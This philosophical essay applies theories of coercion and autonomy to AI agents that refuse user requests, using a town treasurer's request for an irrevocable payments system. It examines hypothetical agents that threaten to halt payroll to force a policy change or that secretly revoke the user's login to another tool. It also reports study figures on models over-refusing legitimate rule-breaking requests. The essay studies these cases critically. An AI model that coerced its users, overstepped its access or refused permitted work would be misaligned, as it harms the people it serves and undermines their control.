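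Someone who threatens to shoot a person or smash her car is threatening to make her worse off than if he did nothing, whereas someone who threatens to withhold something is threatening to do nothing. Whether withholding it makes her worse off depends on whether she could count on getting it. That could mean either that she could predict she would get it or that she was entitled to it, which is the same difference as between the two baselines.

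In Nozick's example, a drug dealer who normally sells drugs to an addict for money tells him that he will supply him today only if the addict beats somebody up. If the addict refuses, he is worse off than he would be under the usual arrangement, so by that comparison the proposal is a threat. It isn't a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be selling him drugs. When the two comparisons conflict, Nozick's rule uses the arrangement the recipient would prefer. The addict would prefer the usual one, so the proposal counts as a threat.

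Suppose the police have arrested the dealer, and a stranger who had nothing to do with the arrest makes the addict the same proposal. This is an offer, because the stranger has never supplied the addict, who had no reason to expect drugs from anyone that day. But the addict faces the same choice with the same craving. On Nozick's account, then, whether the proposal is a threat or an offer depends largely on who used to supply him.

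On Wertheimer's account, even the regular dealer doesn't coerce the addict. The addict has no right to the drugs, so the dealer can withhold them without leaving him worse off than he has a right to be. The addict would probably fail the other test too, since avoiding withdrawal is a poor reason to beat up a stranger. He would fail Raz's requirement of justification for the same reason. He might have a better claim to an excuse, but Raz's rule about preserving one's life has an exception for lives not worth having, which might cover a life that revolves around getting the drug.

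Harry Frankfurt would be more sympathetic to the addict. In his view, a coercive threat arouses a desire so powerful that it moves the victim whether or not he thinks giving in is reasonable. This is why the victim is not responsible for what he does. An addict desperate for a dose could fit that description, but so could an addict facing the stranger's offer. Frankfurt's critics have noted that, on his account, irresistible offers can be coercive too.

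Anderson would ask how the dealer got his power. The dealer does not control an addict who can buy from somebody else on the next street. If the dealer had driven every rival out of town at gunpoint, or had deliberately got the man addicted, the case would look much more like coercion. Anderson gives less weight to power that someone gains through another person's imprudence or bad luck.

Suppose a lifeguard on duty sees a swimmer in trouble and shouts that he'll rescue her if she promises him $500. Lifeguards normally save people without charging, and it is their job, so this is a threat whether the baseline is what normally happens or what he is obliged to do. The swimmer will drown if she refuses, so she has no reasonable alternative. This is clearly coercion by Wertheimer's tests. It also meets Raz's conditions, so long as leaving her to drown counts as bringing about a consequence. The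 lifeguard didn't create the current, but it seems natural to say that his duty to rescue her makes him responsible if she drowns.

If the lifeguard had demanded $500 from every swimmer in trouble all summer, his demand would be an offer by the statistical baseline but still a threat by the moral one. Nozick would also call it a threat, because he uses whichever baseline the swimmer prefers, and the swimmer would prefer a lifeguard who did his job.

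Anderson's account is harder to apply to the lifeguard. He discusses a man trapped in a deep hole whom only one person can rescue. The rescuer has a great deal of control over the trapped man, but Anderson says there is a big difference between finding him there and pushing him in. A rescuer who merely found him and took advantage would be exploiting him, which suggests that the lifeguard exploits the swimmer and doesn't coerce her. However, Anderson also says that officials who use the powers of their office for personal ends use power in a way suited to coercion. A lifeguard has control over a drowning swimmer partly because of his job, since other people on the beach leave the rescue to him. That seems enough to count him as coercing her, though it stretches an account built around force and prisons.

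Suppose the lifeguard is instead a strong swimmer who happens to be walking past. If everyone has a duty to carry out easy rescues, he is threatening to withhold something the drowning woman has a right to, but if there is no such duty, he is offering to sell her his help. A moral baseline can't settle which it is, because the baseline itself depends on what we already believe about duties to strangers, and people have long disagreed about those.

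### Offers with no alternative

Some philosophers object to putting so much weight on whether a proposal is a threat. In an example from Joel Feinberg, which Kiener retells, a millionaire offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the child's mother will have sex with him. She has no right to his money and wouldn't normally get it, so his proposal is an offer on either baseline. Feinberg thinks it coerces her anyway, because her only alternative is unacceptable.

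David Zimmerman's view is narrower. He imagines a destitute man on an island who accepts a job for starvation wages. The job is better than starving, so the proposal is an offer. But if the employer has been preventing anyone from building a boat, Zimmerman thinks the offer coerces, because the man would be better off without the employer's interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this disagreement may be mostly verbal, since the employer seems to coerce the man by preventing the boats from being built, and the job offer takes advantage of that coercion.

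Joan McGregor argues that someone coerces by exploiting superior bargaining power, when the other person depends on him, has no alternative and faces a serious evil without his help. He need not have caused the other person's situation. On this view the lifeguard, the passer-by and the millionaire all coerce, and we don't have to decide who has a duty to whom. But a surgeon who is the only person able to perform a life-saving operation has the same power, and Burra treats a surgeon's fee as valid. McGregor would have to say that a surgeon who charges a fair price isn't exploiting that power, so we would again have to judge what the surgeon may reasonably ask for.

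### Does calling something coercion prove anything?

Wertheimer concluded from cases like these that a true claim of coercion is mostly "the result of a moral inquiry rather than the ground of a moral conclusion" (quoted in Burra). Suppose we are deciding whether to ban rewards for prisoners who take part in experiments. Wertheimer thinks the important questions are whether prisoners can make intelligent judgements about their interests, whether society should give them better alternatives, and whether, if it hasn't, it should let them improve their position anyway. Once we have answered those, we know whether to ban the rewards, and calling them coercive adds nothing.

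Burra takes this further with pairs of threats. A manager tells an employee that he'll fire her if she keeps coming in late, or that he'll fire her unless she sleeps with him. A voter tells a politician that he won't vote for her if she breaks her promises, or that he won't vote for her unless she pays him $10,000. Within each pair the threatened loss is the same, but only the first threat is acceptable. Burra explains the difference by what the power is for. A company lets managers fire people so that the work gets done, and people have votes so that they can hold politicians to account. A manager who threatens dismissal to get sex is abusing a power meant for another purpose. Burra thinks this explanation doesn't need to mention freedom or autonomy.

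Raz could try to draw the same distinctions by saying that the acceptable threats don't express disrespect, or that they encourage people to live worthwhile lives. Burra grants this, but his instinct, which he doesn't claim to have proved, is that Raz would be getting the right answers for the wrong reasons. Burra's explanation does seem more natural for the voter, whose demand for $10,000 is wrong because it corrupts an election, however little it affects the politician's control over her life.

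Raz would probably accept that coercion depends on morality, since he thinks concepts come from theories and not the other way round. He also concedes that harm gets its specific meaning from a moral theory. If coercion does too, the principle that governments may coerce only to prevent harm relies on prior moral judgements about both harm and coercion. The principle might still summarise Raz's theory well, but it would give little guidance to anyone who didn't already accept the theory.

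Garnett explains why philosophers still find the label useful. Many now agree that the morally interesting kinds of coercion support one or more of three inferences. First, if A coerces B into doing something, A acts wrongly unless he has a substantial justification. Second, it is presumptively wrong to hold B fully responsible for what he did. Third, if B was coerced into consenting or making a promise, it is presumptively wrong to hold him to it. The label can therefore be useful even if we need a moral inquiry to apply it, much as a jury's verdict results from a trial and is also the ground for a sentence.

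This answers the objection only in part. The inference that A acted wrongly is the least useful, at least on Wertheimer's account. We had to show that the corrupt pharmacist was proposing to violate his patient's right to the medicine before we could say that he coerces her, so we can't then use the coercion to prove that his proposal was wrong. Likewise, anyone who calls a refusal to help coercive in order to show that it is wrong must first show that the person had a right to the help.

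The inferences about B are more informative, because their conclusions aren't already among the premises. From the pharmacist's wrong and the patient's lack of alternatives, we conclude that she can ask for her $50 back and that nobody should blame her for paying a bribe. We could reach the same conclusions without the word "coercion", by saying that she paid under a wrongful threat she couldn't reasonably resist. But "coercion" is shorter, and it groups cases that might otherwise seem unrelated.

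A single concept of coercion can run together cases that we should keep apart. Kiener points out that a threat to break a man's windows unless he kills someone wrongfully interferes with him, and so might count as coercion in that sense, but it would not reduce his blame for the killing. If the same threat were used to make him sign a contract, it might not invalidate his consent either, since he could perhaps get compensation for the windows later. Some theorists conclude that there are several kinds of coercion. Showing that a threat is coercive in one of these senses does not show that it is coercive in the others.

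Garnett grants some merit to the worry that a moralised idea of coercion can't be a foundation for moral and political theories. Part of his solution is a second concept of coercion, in which being coerced is bad for a person whether or not anyone wrongs him. To be coerced in this sense is to be subject to another person's will. When A coerces B in this way through a threat or an offer, B has no reasonable choice but to do what A wants, and A's will has brought this about in the right way. Garnett thinks we can recognise this without knowing who has a right to what.

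He also argues that such subjection is different from losing options. His example is a prisoner who has spent so long in jail that freedom terrifies her. During a riot, another inmate threatens to beat her up unless she escapes, and she does. She now has far more options than she would have had in her cell, but she has acted under someone else's will. Or suppose a highwayman would have collapsed from a heart attack if his victim had defied him. The victim doesn't know this and hands over his money. The victim could have kept it unharmed, so the highwayman has not prevented him from doing anything, but has clearly coerced him.

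This concept suits Raz much better than Wertheimer's does, because Raz's independence condition is also about subjecting one person's will to another's. A government can admit that its drink-driving law coerces the reluctant driver in this sense, and then defend the law by the deaths it prevents. But the concept is also much wider. Garnett applies it to a man in extreme poverty who sells a kidney for $1,000 because he sees no other way to get money, and to someone who abandons a religious community because a partner he can't imagine living without threatens to end the relationship. The partner may have every right to leave. Calling the ultimatum coercive in this sense means that it is bad for the person who gives in, whether or not the partner did anything wrong.

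## Does an AI coerce a user by refusing to help?

Raz thinks coercion requires a threat, and the treasurer's agent doesn't appear to threaten her when it declines to build a payments system that nobody can switch off. But the drug dealer and lifeguard cases show that a person can threaten someone just by proposing to withhold help. So whether a refusal is coercive depends on what else comes with it.

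Suppose the agent already runs the town's payroll. Her request could go wrong in four ways:

- Plain refusal: the agent declines to build the system. Other AI tools would build it, and so would a programmer.
- Ultimatum: the agent declines and adds that it will stop all its other work for the town, including the payroll, unless she drops the plan altogether.
- Block: the agent declines, the treasurer turns to another tool, and the agent cancels her login to it without warning.
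- Sole provider: the agent declines as in the plain refusal, but nobody else could build the system.

Against Raz's conditions and the two baselines, they come out as follows:

| | Plain refusal | Ultimatum | Block | Sole provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent announce a consequence that depends on what she does? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Does it do so to make her drop the plan? | No | Yes | No | No |
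| Is the consequence weighty and credible? | None announced | Yes | None announced | None announced |
| Does she drop the plan to avoid it? | No | Yes, if she gives in | No | No |
| Would it justify or excuse giving in? | None announced | Yes | None announced | None announced |
| If she persists, is she worse off than normal? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| If she persists, is she worse off than she has a right to be? | No | Yes, if she has a right to the payroll service | Yes | Only if she has a right to the help |

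### Refusals with and without a threat

A threat attaches a consequence to something a person might do. In the plain refusal, the agent won't build the irrevocable system whether or not the treasurer keeps asking. She may be disappointed, but she couldn't avoid any consequence by giving in.

The agent's willingness to build a revocable system instead is an offer under both baselines, though someone might see it as a threat. She could hear it as "accept a design that officials can shut down, or get nothing from me", which does depend on her choice. But the outcome she likes less is having no new system, which was her situation before she asked, and she has no right to the agent's help with every design she thinks of.

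The statistical baseline gives a different result if the agent normally builds whatever people ask for. Suppose it built an irrevocable system for a neighboring town in March, and the company changed its rules in April. The treasurer is worse off than she could have predicted, though no worse off than she has a right to be. Nozick's rule for conflicting baselines would make the refusal a threat, as it did with the addict's regular dealer. But the refusal still wouldn't meet Raz's conditions for coercion, because losing one supplier among several is not a weighty reason to give up a plan.

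The man who wants to hand over his own finances can't claim coercion either. He has a better case than the treasurer for being allowed to do this, since he binds only himself. But even if he has a right to do it, that doesn't entitle him to somebody else's help.

The ultimatum meets all of Raz's conditions if the treasurer gives in. The agent names a consequence in order to stop her, she believes it, and two hundred people will miss their wages if she persists. The requirement of justification is easy to meet because the agent demands so little. The treasurer needs little excuse for shelving a reform so that the staff can pay their rent. If she instead moves the payroll to another company and continues with the reform, the agent has tried to coerce her and failed.

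The baselines can lead to different conclusions about the ultimatum. The payroll normally runs, so stopping it would leave the town worse off than usual. But if the agent proposes to end the service with the three months' notice the contract requires, the town has no right to more, and Wertheimer would find no coercion. If the agent proposes to stop the payroll the night before payday, in breach of contract, he would find coercion as long as she has no reasonable alternative. On Raz's conditions, the notice matters only because it makes the loss less serious.

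In both the plain refusal and the ultimatum, the agent proposes to withhold work. Grant Lamond's account explains why this is more troubling in the ultimatum. He thinks coercive threats are distinctively wrong because the person making them proposes to do something "because it is unwelcome to the recipient". The agent that won't build the irrevocable system would refuse even if the treasurer hardly cared. The agent that threatens to stop the payroll has no objection to running payrolls, and stopping this one is useful only because it would hurt. Stephen White adds that a person who makes a conditional threat shifts responsibility for carrying it out onto the person threatened. If the clerks go unpaid on Friday, the treasurer will feel responsible, which seems unfair when the agent could have paid them.

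Some conditional refusals are more defensible. An accountant may say that she'll resign unless her client stops falsifying his books, because otherwise she would be helping him do it. Burra suggests that people should use a power for the purpose for which they have it, which fits this case well. An agent that refused to send the payroll through the irrevocable system would be in the accountant's position, but if it stopped the payroll to end a separate project, it would be using the town's dependence for something the town never hired it to do.

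### Blocking her way

The block doesn't meet Raz's conditions for coercion, because the agent announces nothing and the treasurer has no chance to give in. She finds that the other tool no longer accepts her password. Yet the agent has done much more to her than it does in the plain refusal, because it has taken away a tool she could use before. Unless the council has told the agent to police her software, she is worse off than she has a right to be.

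In 1966, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas gave a definition of force that distinguishes the block from the plain refusal. Part of it covers preventing a man, despite all his efforts, from doing something he wants to do and "which he otherwise could have done by himself alone". The treasurer could have logged in to the other tool by herself, so the block takes away something she could already do. That makes it obstruction, even though it contains no threat. The plain refusal only fails to add to what she could do, because having the first agent build the system required that agent's work.

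Philosophers disagree about whether obstruction is also coercion. David Miller holds that coercion means inducing a particular action and that prevention is a separate concept (reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*). Gorr (1986), in *Toward A Theory of Coercion*, similarly denies that physical force alone can coerce. Anderson's enforcement account would probably count the block as coercion, because the agent has the power to stop her and uses it. Either way, the agent has interfered with her, and the interference may be harder to escape than a threat, which she could defy.

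A warning wouldn't necessarily turn the block into coercion in Raz's sense. If the agent said it would cancel any login she created, she would lose only a few minutes by trying. She might give up because trying was pointless, but not to avoid a penalty. To coerce her, the agent would have to threaten something worse, such as locking her out of the town's existing accounts.

### The assistant that won't buy meat

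The sole provider tells the treasurer exactly what the agent tells her in the plain refusal. Scarcity would make a threat more serious, but neither makes one. Even Garnett's wider concept of coercion, in which one person's will is subjected to another's, doesn't obviously apply, because the agent isn't using its refusal to get her to do anything.

Still, if the only capable agent refuses, the user can't have what she wants, and some people will think this is what matters. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) take this worry seriously in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. They ask whether experts in ethics or the people an AI system affects should decide which values it follows. One reason for giving affected people a say is to prevent illegitimate coercion. Their example is a personal AI assistant that doesn't let its user buy meat because its rules forbid it, so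 she ends up living by a standard she doesn't accept.

Steingrüber and Baum think the problem here is coercive power, not authority. They describe coercive power as the power to "restrict other people's freedom to act as they desire". A person with authority, such as a teacher with pupils, can give others a reason to act by issuing a command. A self-driving car that won't go above a certain speed goes slower without commanding anyone to slow down.

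On their view, if anyone coerces the user, it is the person or organisation that chose the assistant's rules, with the AI as the means. The coercion would be indirect, but they argue that it could still be real. In an abusive relationship, one partner can coerce the other by limiting what she can do with her bank account, and a company might similarly coerce a user by limiting what she can do with an AI. Raz also requires that the coercer act for a purpose, and the company may have had one in setting the rule even if AI agents have no purposes.

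But the bank account comparison fits some refusals better than others. The abusive partner keeps someone from money that is already hers, and an assistant that froze its user's card at the butcher's would do the same. If the assistant only declined to place the order, she could still buy the meat herself. "Does not let you buy meat" could describe either case, but only freezing the card obstructs her.

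Steingrüber and Baum think that whether the assistant coerces its user depends on whether she can readily go elsewhere. If she can use a different AI or buy the meat herself, the assistant coerces her no more than a supermarket that sells only vegan food does, or a bowling club that doesn't let men wear skirts. If the assistant has become the standard way to shop, by law or in practice, and she can't buy meat without great difficulty, then its makers may be coercing her. One way to prevent this is to ensure that people always have several AIs with different values to choose from.

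Even if an AI's rules coerced people, it wouldn't follow that the public should write them. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the argument for public control also needs to show that the coercion is unjustified, that a democratic process could justify it, and that experts couldn't prevent it. They find difficulties at each step. The argument relies on uncertainty about ethics, since nobody can prove that the rule about meat is correct, but it also assumes with some confidence that coercion is wrong. Experts might defend their rules with a method for acting under moral uncertainty, such as weighting each moral theory by its plausibility and choosing the option with the best total score. A democratic vote also rests on moral assumptions, such as that every vote should count equally, which some of the people affected might reject. And the rules everyone could accept might be too few to govern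 an AI's behaviour.

Steingrüber and Baum's idea of coercive power is wider than Raz's because it doesn't require a threat. On both accounts, the plain refusal is not coercion. In the sole provider case, the treasurer wants the irrevocable system and can't go elsewhere, so the company may be coercing her by Steingrüber and Baum's test, but it isn't on Raz's conditions. The two accounts can also give different results for the speed-limited car if the passenger has no other way to travel.

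The test of going elsewhere also has trouble with the block. If the agent cancels the treasurer's login to one tool and a dozen others remain, she can still easily get her system built, so by this test nobody has coerced her. That may be right, but the agent has still interfered with her on purpose, which counting her remaining options doesn't show.

A wide definition of coercion also needs an account of what it means to restrict someone. Suppose a patient needs a kidney, and the only match in the world refuses to donate. The patient can't do what he desires and has nowhere else to go, but it would be very strange to say that the other person coerces him by keeping her kidney. Steingrüber and Baum could sensibly reply that she doesn't restrict his freedom and only declines to extend it, but the company behind the sole agent could say the same about the treasurer. Steingrüber and Baum acknowledge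 that it would take more argument to show that an AI's rules can coerce its users at all. A large part of that missing argument seems to be an account of how restricting someone's freedom differs from declining to extend it.

### The only spring in the desert

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that a monopolist could sometimes coerce people. *Hayek's Conception of Freedom* quotes his example from *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). People settle at an oasis, assuming they will always be able to buy water at a reasonable price. Then, perhaps because another spring dries up, they must do whatever the owner of the remaining spring demands to survive. Hayek calls this a clear case of coercion. But he says that a monopolist who can't withhold an indispensable supply does not coerce anyone, "however unpleasant his demands may be".

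The town does not need a payments system that nobody can switch off the way the settlers need water, because it can go on paying its bills through the system it already has. The owner of the spring also uses the settlers' thirst to get something he wants from them, whereas the agent that declines to build the system asks for nothing in return.

Hayek had trouble explaining why the owner coerces anyone. Hamowy, in *Hamowy’s Critique of Hayek’s Concept of Freedom*, objected that Hayek's definition made ordinary bargains coercive. He imagined being invited to a party on condition that he wash all the silver and china. The host would be coercing him by Hayek's definition if he cared enough about the prestige of attending. Hayek (1981), in *Hayek’s Response to Hamowy’s Critique*, first published in 1961, answered that a coercer must put someone in a position that the person regards as worse than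 if the coercer had not acted. A host who offers another way to spend the evening doesn't do that, even if he asks for a lot of washing-up.

By that standard, the owner of the spring doesn't seem to coerce the settlers either. He didn't dry up the other spring, and they are better off buying his water at a dreadful price than having none. Hayek answers that people regard some services as "rights to be counted upon", so refusing to provide them except on unusual terms does make people worse off. He says the same about the only doctor who can perform an urgent life-saving operation, and thinks the doctor should have a legal duty to operate even if the patient can't pay. So the owner's demands are coercive because the settlers have a right to the water, and his being the only seller matters because it helps to give them that right.

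An article from the Mises Institute rejects this. It argues that the owner is responsible for his own actions and property, not for the desert, and that a town's only physician coerces nobody by leaving during an epidemic or by charging a very high price. The article seems right about the physician who leaves. He may be doing something terrible, but he isn't getting his patients to do anything. But if he stayed and agreed to treat only those who voted for his brother, he would be using their danger to control them, and not having started the epidemic would be a poor defence.

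Hayek's example of the spring therefore applies more to the ultimatum than to the refusal to build. A town that runs its wages, pensions and water bills through one agent, and has no clerks left to take over, depends on that agent much as the settlers depend on the spring. If the company threatened to stop the service to dictate the town's policies, Hayek would have good reason to call the threat coercion.

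This dependence may be wrong even if the company never makes a demand. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) lists domination and exploitation separately from coercion among the ways AI assistance can go wrong. If domination means having the power to interfere with someone at will, a company that could dictate terms to the town dominates it, even if the company hasn't done so yet.

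### Contracts and reliance

A customer who has paid in advance is in a stronger position than the settlers, who had to claim a right to water without a contract. Gorr describes someone who takes $5,000 for a service and then refuses to perform it unless the customer pays another $5,000. If the customer pays, the seller has plainly coerced him. This could be a problem for Gorr, who distinguishes coercion sharply from exploitation, because the seller seems only to propose not to do something. He answers that the seller, by making the original agreement, started a course of events that would leave the customer with neither the money nor the service. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that proposing to break a contract can presumably be a threat, but leaves open whether proposing to break a promise can be one.

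Whether a contract entitles the treasurer to the agent's help depends on what the company promised. If she subscribes to a general-purpose agent on terms that let it decline some requests, she has paid for access to the agent, not for any particular piece of work. A refusal within those terms leaves her no worse off than she has a right to be.

Suppose instead that the company took payment and promised to deliver the irrevocable system by June. If she had the authority to order it, which is doubtful, the refusal is a breach of contract and she can ask for her money back, but it still isn't coercion. A builder who takes a deposit and never turns up has cheated his customer without making her do anything. Gorr's seller coerces because he uses the breach to get more money. The company would coerce in the same way if it finished the system and then withheld it until she dropped some other project.

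Reliance without a contract is harder to assess, because people can rely on things they have no claim to, as the addict relied on his dealer. Reliance has a better claim to respect when the provider encouraged it and the other person gave something up as a result. Suppose the company advertised for years that its agent would build any payments system a customer could design, and the town let its two programmers go. If the agent then refuses without warning, the town is worse off than if it had never dealt with the company. The company should probably make up for that, perhaps by giving notice or paying for a replacement programmer, but it doesn't follow that it must build the irrevocable system.

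The agent's obligations also grow once it has started work. Suppose it switches off the old payments system and then refuses to finish the new one, so that the town can't pay anybody. The agent has then created the emergency, which is more than declining to help. It should have raised its doubts before starting, as a surgeon should before making the first cut. The town now has a strong claim to a working system, but the agent could satisfy that claim by restoring the old system or by finishing a new one that officials can shut down.

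### A doctor's conscientious refusal

Doctors sometimes refuse on moral grounds to provide treatment that their patients can legally receive. In many countries, a doctor who objects to abortion does not have to perform one, though professional rules often require her to tell the patient where else to go.

A refusal with a referral is much like the plain refusal. The doctor makes no threat, and the patient leaves with the name of someone who will help. She may have a right to the treatment, but in a public health service the duty to provide it normally falls on the service as a whole, not on this doctor, and the referral lets the service meet that duty.

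A refusal without a referral isn't a threat either, but it can be much worse for the patient. Unlike most shopkeepers, doctors can control whether someone gets help elsewhere. If a specialist won't see a patient without a letter from her doctor, a doctor who withholds the letter keeps her from the specialist too. The doctor has only failed to act, but the effect is much the same as actively blocking the patient's access. If no other doctor is within reach and the patient will die without treatment, Hayek's duty to operate leaves little room for the doctor's objection.

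An AI agent can also be a gatekeeper. Suppose it holds the town's payment records, and the treasurer asks for a copy so that a programmer can build her system. The records belong to the town, so the agent would obstruct her by withholding them, just as it would by cancelling her login. If it only wants to decline the work, it should say so openly (a disguised refusal could be manipulation) and let her take the records elsewhere.

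Whether the AI should also recommend another builder depends on why it refuses. A doctor who objects to abortion can refer the patient to another doctor because she doesn't think her own conscience should settle what treatment the patient gets. But a doctor who won't prescribe opioids to a man who plans to sell them wants to keep the drugs from reaching other people, so it would be absurd for her to refer him to a colleague who would prescribe them.

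The treasurer's request is more like the opioid case, since her system would bind officials and residents who never agreed to it. The man with the finances is more like the ordinary patient, and it might be kinder to tell him who would take the job. But if the agent didn't, it would only be withholding a favour, and he could still look for someone himself.

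## Can a refusal that does not coerce still reduce autonomy?

Raz thinks an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options as well as freedom from coercion, so a plain refusal to help can matter to autonomy even if it is only non-assistance. For someone who thinks freedom is just the absence of interference, such a refusal would raise no further question. In Raz's example of the Man in the Pit, nobody coerces the man, but he has too few options to live autonomously. If a hiker with a rope refuses to help him out, she doesn't coerce him either, but he will remain in that condition for the rest of his life.

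### When withholding help is harm

Raz holds that we can harm people by failing in a duty to them, and he used this view to defend taxes for schools. The view also covers refusals. In a passage that Tahzib quotes, Raz writes that "One can harm another by denying him what is due to him".

The hiker leaves the man no worse off than he was before she arrived, though much worse off than if she had thrown him the rope. The second comparison can't be the test for harm, since it would make it harmful to refuse to lend a neighbour a car. Raz instead compares the man's situation with how it should be, which depends on what the hiker owed him. If people owe strangers anything, they owe them easy rescues, so on Raz's view she probably harms him.

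An AI's refusal can harm someone in the same way. Suppose a county has a legal duty to help people who can't read well with their benefit forms, and gives the job to an AI agent. The agent openly declines to help one woman because it mistakes her unusual household for fraud. She is no worse off than the day before, and she is free to fill in the form herself, but she can't manage it. The refusal still harms her because it denies her help the county owed her.

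The treasurer would need to show that someone owed her an irrevocable payments system. That is hard to derive from Raz's duty to secure an adequate range of options, because a range can be adequate even if it lacks many particular options.

Wall distinguishes having an interest in an option from having a claim to it. He describes a man who has organised his life around family farming until the market drives family farms out of business. The farmer has a strong interest in being able to keep farming, but he has a claim to that option only if his interest is strong enough to justify imposing duties on other people. Wall accepts that a society may decide the burden on others is too great. He thinks it should then admit that it is putting other interests ahead of the farmer's autonomy, rather than reassure itself that he had enough options all along.

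The man who wants to hand over his finances has some interest in the arrangement, and the agent's refusal sets that interest back. It doesn't follow that the agent owed him the arrangement or harmed him by refusing.

### One option fewer, or too few

Most lost options make little difference to anyone's autonomy. According to Burra, Raz thinks this is true even of some options that coercion removes, because an autonomous life does not need such trivial options. It is more serious to be left without an adequate range of options. Raz admits that it is "an enormously difficult problem" to say how much control over one's life is enough.

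Raz's test is whether people can use the capacities they have an innate drive to use. Wall thinks this is too easy to pass without a fuller list of those drives. The Old Order Amish have plenty of opportunities to move about, love people and occupy their minds, but Wall doesn't think their community supports autonomy. The test also concerns human beings in general, so it can miss options that a particular person needs. Wall calls an option vital if someone must have it to go on living the life he has chosen. Raz similarly says that the longer and more deeply people commit themselves to a project, the less able they are to replace it.

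The same refusal can affect one person much more than another. If the treasurer got the idea of an irrevocable system from a podcast last week, she loses very little. If she has fought corruption in the town for twenty years, the refusal affects a project central to her life. But even then, her vital option is to work for honest government, and she can still do that with independent audits, published accounts and a payments system that can be switched off only if several officials agree.

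Wall also argues that an adequate range of options need not be the best one, since someone with enough options may still be better off with one more that interests him. A refusal can therefore make a person's options slightly worse while leaving them adequate. This gives others some reason to help, but the burden of helping can easily outweigh that reason.

Losing an option through a company's decision may seem worse than losing it through bad luck. Wall thinks that unjustified interference makes a person's remaining options worse because it spoils the relationships in which she pursues them. But he thinks this loss is large only when the interference comes from someone who plays a large part in her life, such as a spouse or an employer. It is small when the interference comes from a stranger, and vanishingly small when it comes from the government of a large modern society. The loss from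 an AI company's wrongful refusal would probably be closer to the loss from a government's interference than from a spouse's, though this could change for someone who relied on the company's agent all day.

Refusals can also add up. If a few AI systems handled most people's banking, job applications and legal advice, and all declined the same unconventional requests, someone with unusual plans could be shut out of a large part of life even though each refusal was minor.

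### The option of giving up options

The option to surrender control permanently differs from most options because taking it removes others. Wall observes that the best set of options a person can have now may include some that would leave her with a worse set later. When having the best options now conflicts with having better ones later, he thinks we should generally favour whatever makes her whole life more autonomous. By that standard, the man may be better off without the option of handing over his finances for good. If he is thirty-five now and the agent refuses, he will still control his money at fifty, when he may have children, a different job or better judgement.

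He could answer that he is trying to protect his future choices. Wall uses the sirens that Ulysses sailed past, whose song no one could resist, to show that an extra option can undermine a person's control of his own life. The man might say that access to his own bank account does this to him. That is a good reason to give up access for a while. Ulysses had his crew tie him up, but he expected them to untie him once the ship had passed the island. An AI that returned control on ninety days' notice would stop most impulsive purchases and still let the man change his mind. This arrangement would also be ordinary delegation, so the AI would have no reason of this kind to refuse.

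Suppose, though, that the AI would manage his money exactly as he would choose. Wall, drawing on a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, imagines people who always get what they would have chosen but never get to choose. They may be perfectly satisfied, but they don't shape their own lives. So even a flawless AI would leave the man with less of a part in shaping his life, though he might consider this a fair exchange for not having to think about his pension.

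### Does losing a bad option cost anything?

If permanent surrender is simply a bad option, Raz can answer that people lose nothing of value when a bad option disappears. Penner adds that this holds only if other things are equal, so a state removing bad options must not infringe basic liberties in the process. On this view, an AI that won't help a fraudster design a fake charity takes nothing of value from him.

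David Enoch calls this view too strong in *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*. He makes the same objection to the claim behind it, that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good. Wall also has doubts, which he explains by distinguishing worthless options from immoral ones.

Raz's example of a worthless option is counting pebbles on a beach. He thinks anyone who wants to do this must mistakenly believe there is something good about it, so having the option doesn't serve their interests. Wall largely agrees, but adds that someone may become more autonomous by deliberately turning down a worthless option for a better one. The concession is fairly small, since people will always have plenty of chances to choose badly without anyone supplying more.

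Immoral options are harder, because people can pursue good things in bad ways. Wall uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of the painter Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to make his masterpieces in Polynesia. Gauguin wrongs his family, but the painting is worth doing, and Wall thinks Gauguin has a real interest in being able to go. Gauguin has no claim to the option, though, because nobody has a claim to treat other people wrongly.

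The treasurer is in a similar position. Honest spending is a worthwhile goal, but she would pursue it by binding officials and residents who never agreed to her plan. Wall would say she may lose something when the agent refuses, while Raz would say she loses nothing of value if the option is immoral. She has no claim to the agent's help on either view.

The man with the finances is a harder case for Raz. His plan may be foolish, but it isn't wicked, and it isn't as pointless as counting pebbles, because it would free him from a real worry. Raz says that autonomy requires "only the availability of morally acceptable options", and a foolish option can be morally acceptable. So Raz can't dismiss the man's loss just because the plan is unwise. A better answer is that the man has many other ways to manage his money and therefore still has an adequate range of options. Enoch's criticism doesn't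 undermine this answer, because even if bad options matter to some extent, losing one rarely leaves a person with too few options.

Raz's argument also helps an AI company only if its AI refuses things that really are bad. An AI that couldn't tell good options from bad ones would withhold both.

### How often do AI systems refuse?

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models distinguish rules that deserve obedience from rules that don't. They used an AI model to write 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule. Some of the rules were sound. In the other cases, an illegitimate authority had imposed the rule, the rule itself was indefensible, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords, and one request came from a journalist under authoritarian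 censorship. Automated checks rejected cases where the injustice was debatable or where the way of breaking the rule, such as forgery, gave a model a separate reason to refuse.

The researchers gave the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. GPT-5.4 classified the answers, and two human reviewers who checked 200 of them agreed closely with it about whether the models had helped. The models declined 75.4% of the requests to break rules that didn't deserve obedience, counting answers that offered sympathy or suggested legal channels without giving the help requested. Their answers varied somewhat with the kind of rule, since they helped with 24.6% of these requests but only 4.2% of the requests to break sound rules.

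They helped least often, in 22.7% of cases, when the rule was valid but the user had a good reason to be an exception. This is worrying if Wall is right that people's need for an option depends on their history and commitments.

Some of these refusals may have been reasonable. An automated check found that 57.4% of the requests about defective rules required knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to get around a security system. But the models also declined 59.6% of the remaining requests. GPT-5.4 classified about 70% of all the unhelpful answers as mentioning a harm separate from breaking the rule, which would make many of them less blind than the paper's title suggests. Pattison and colleagues think that figure is too high, and their human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 identified such harms too readily.

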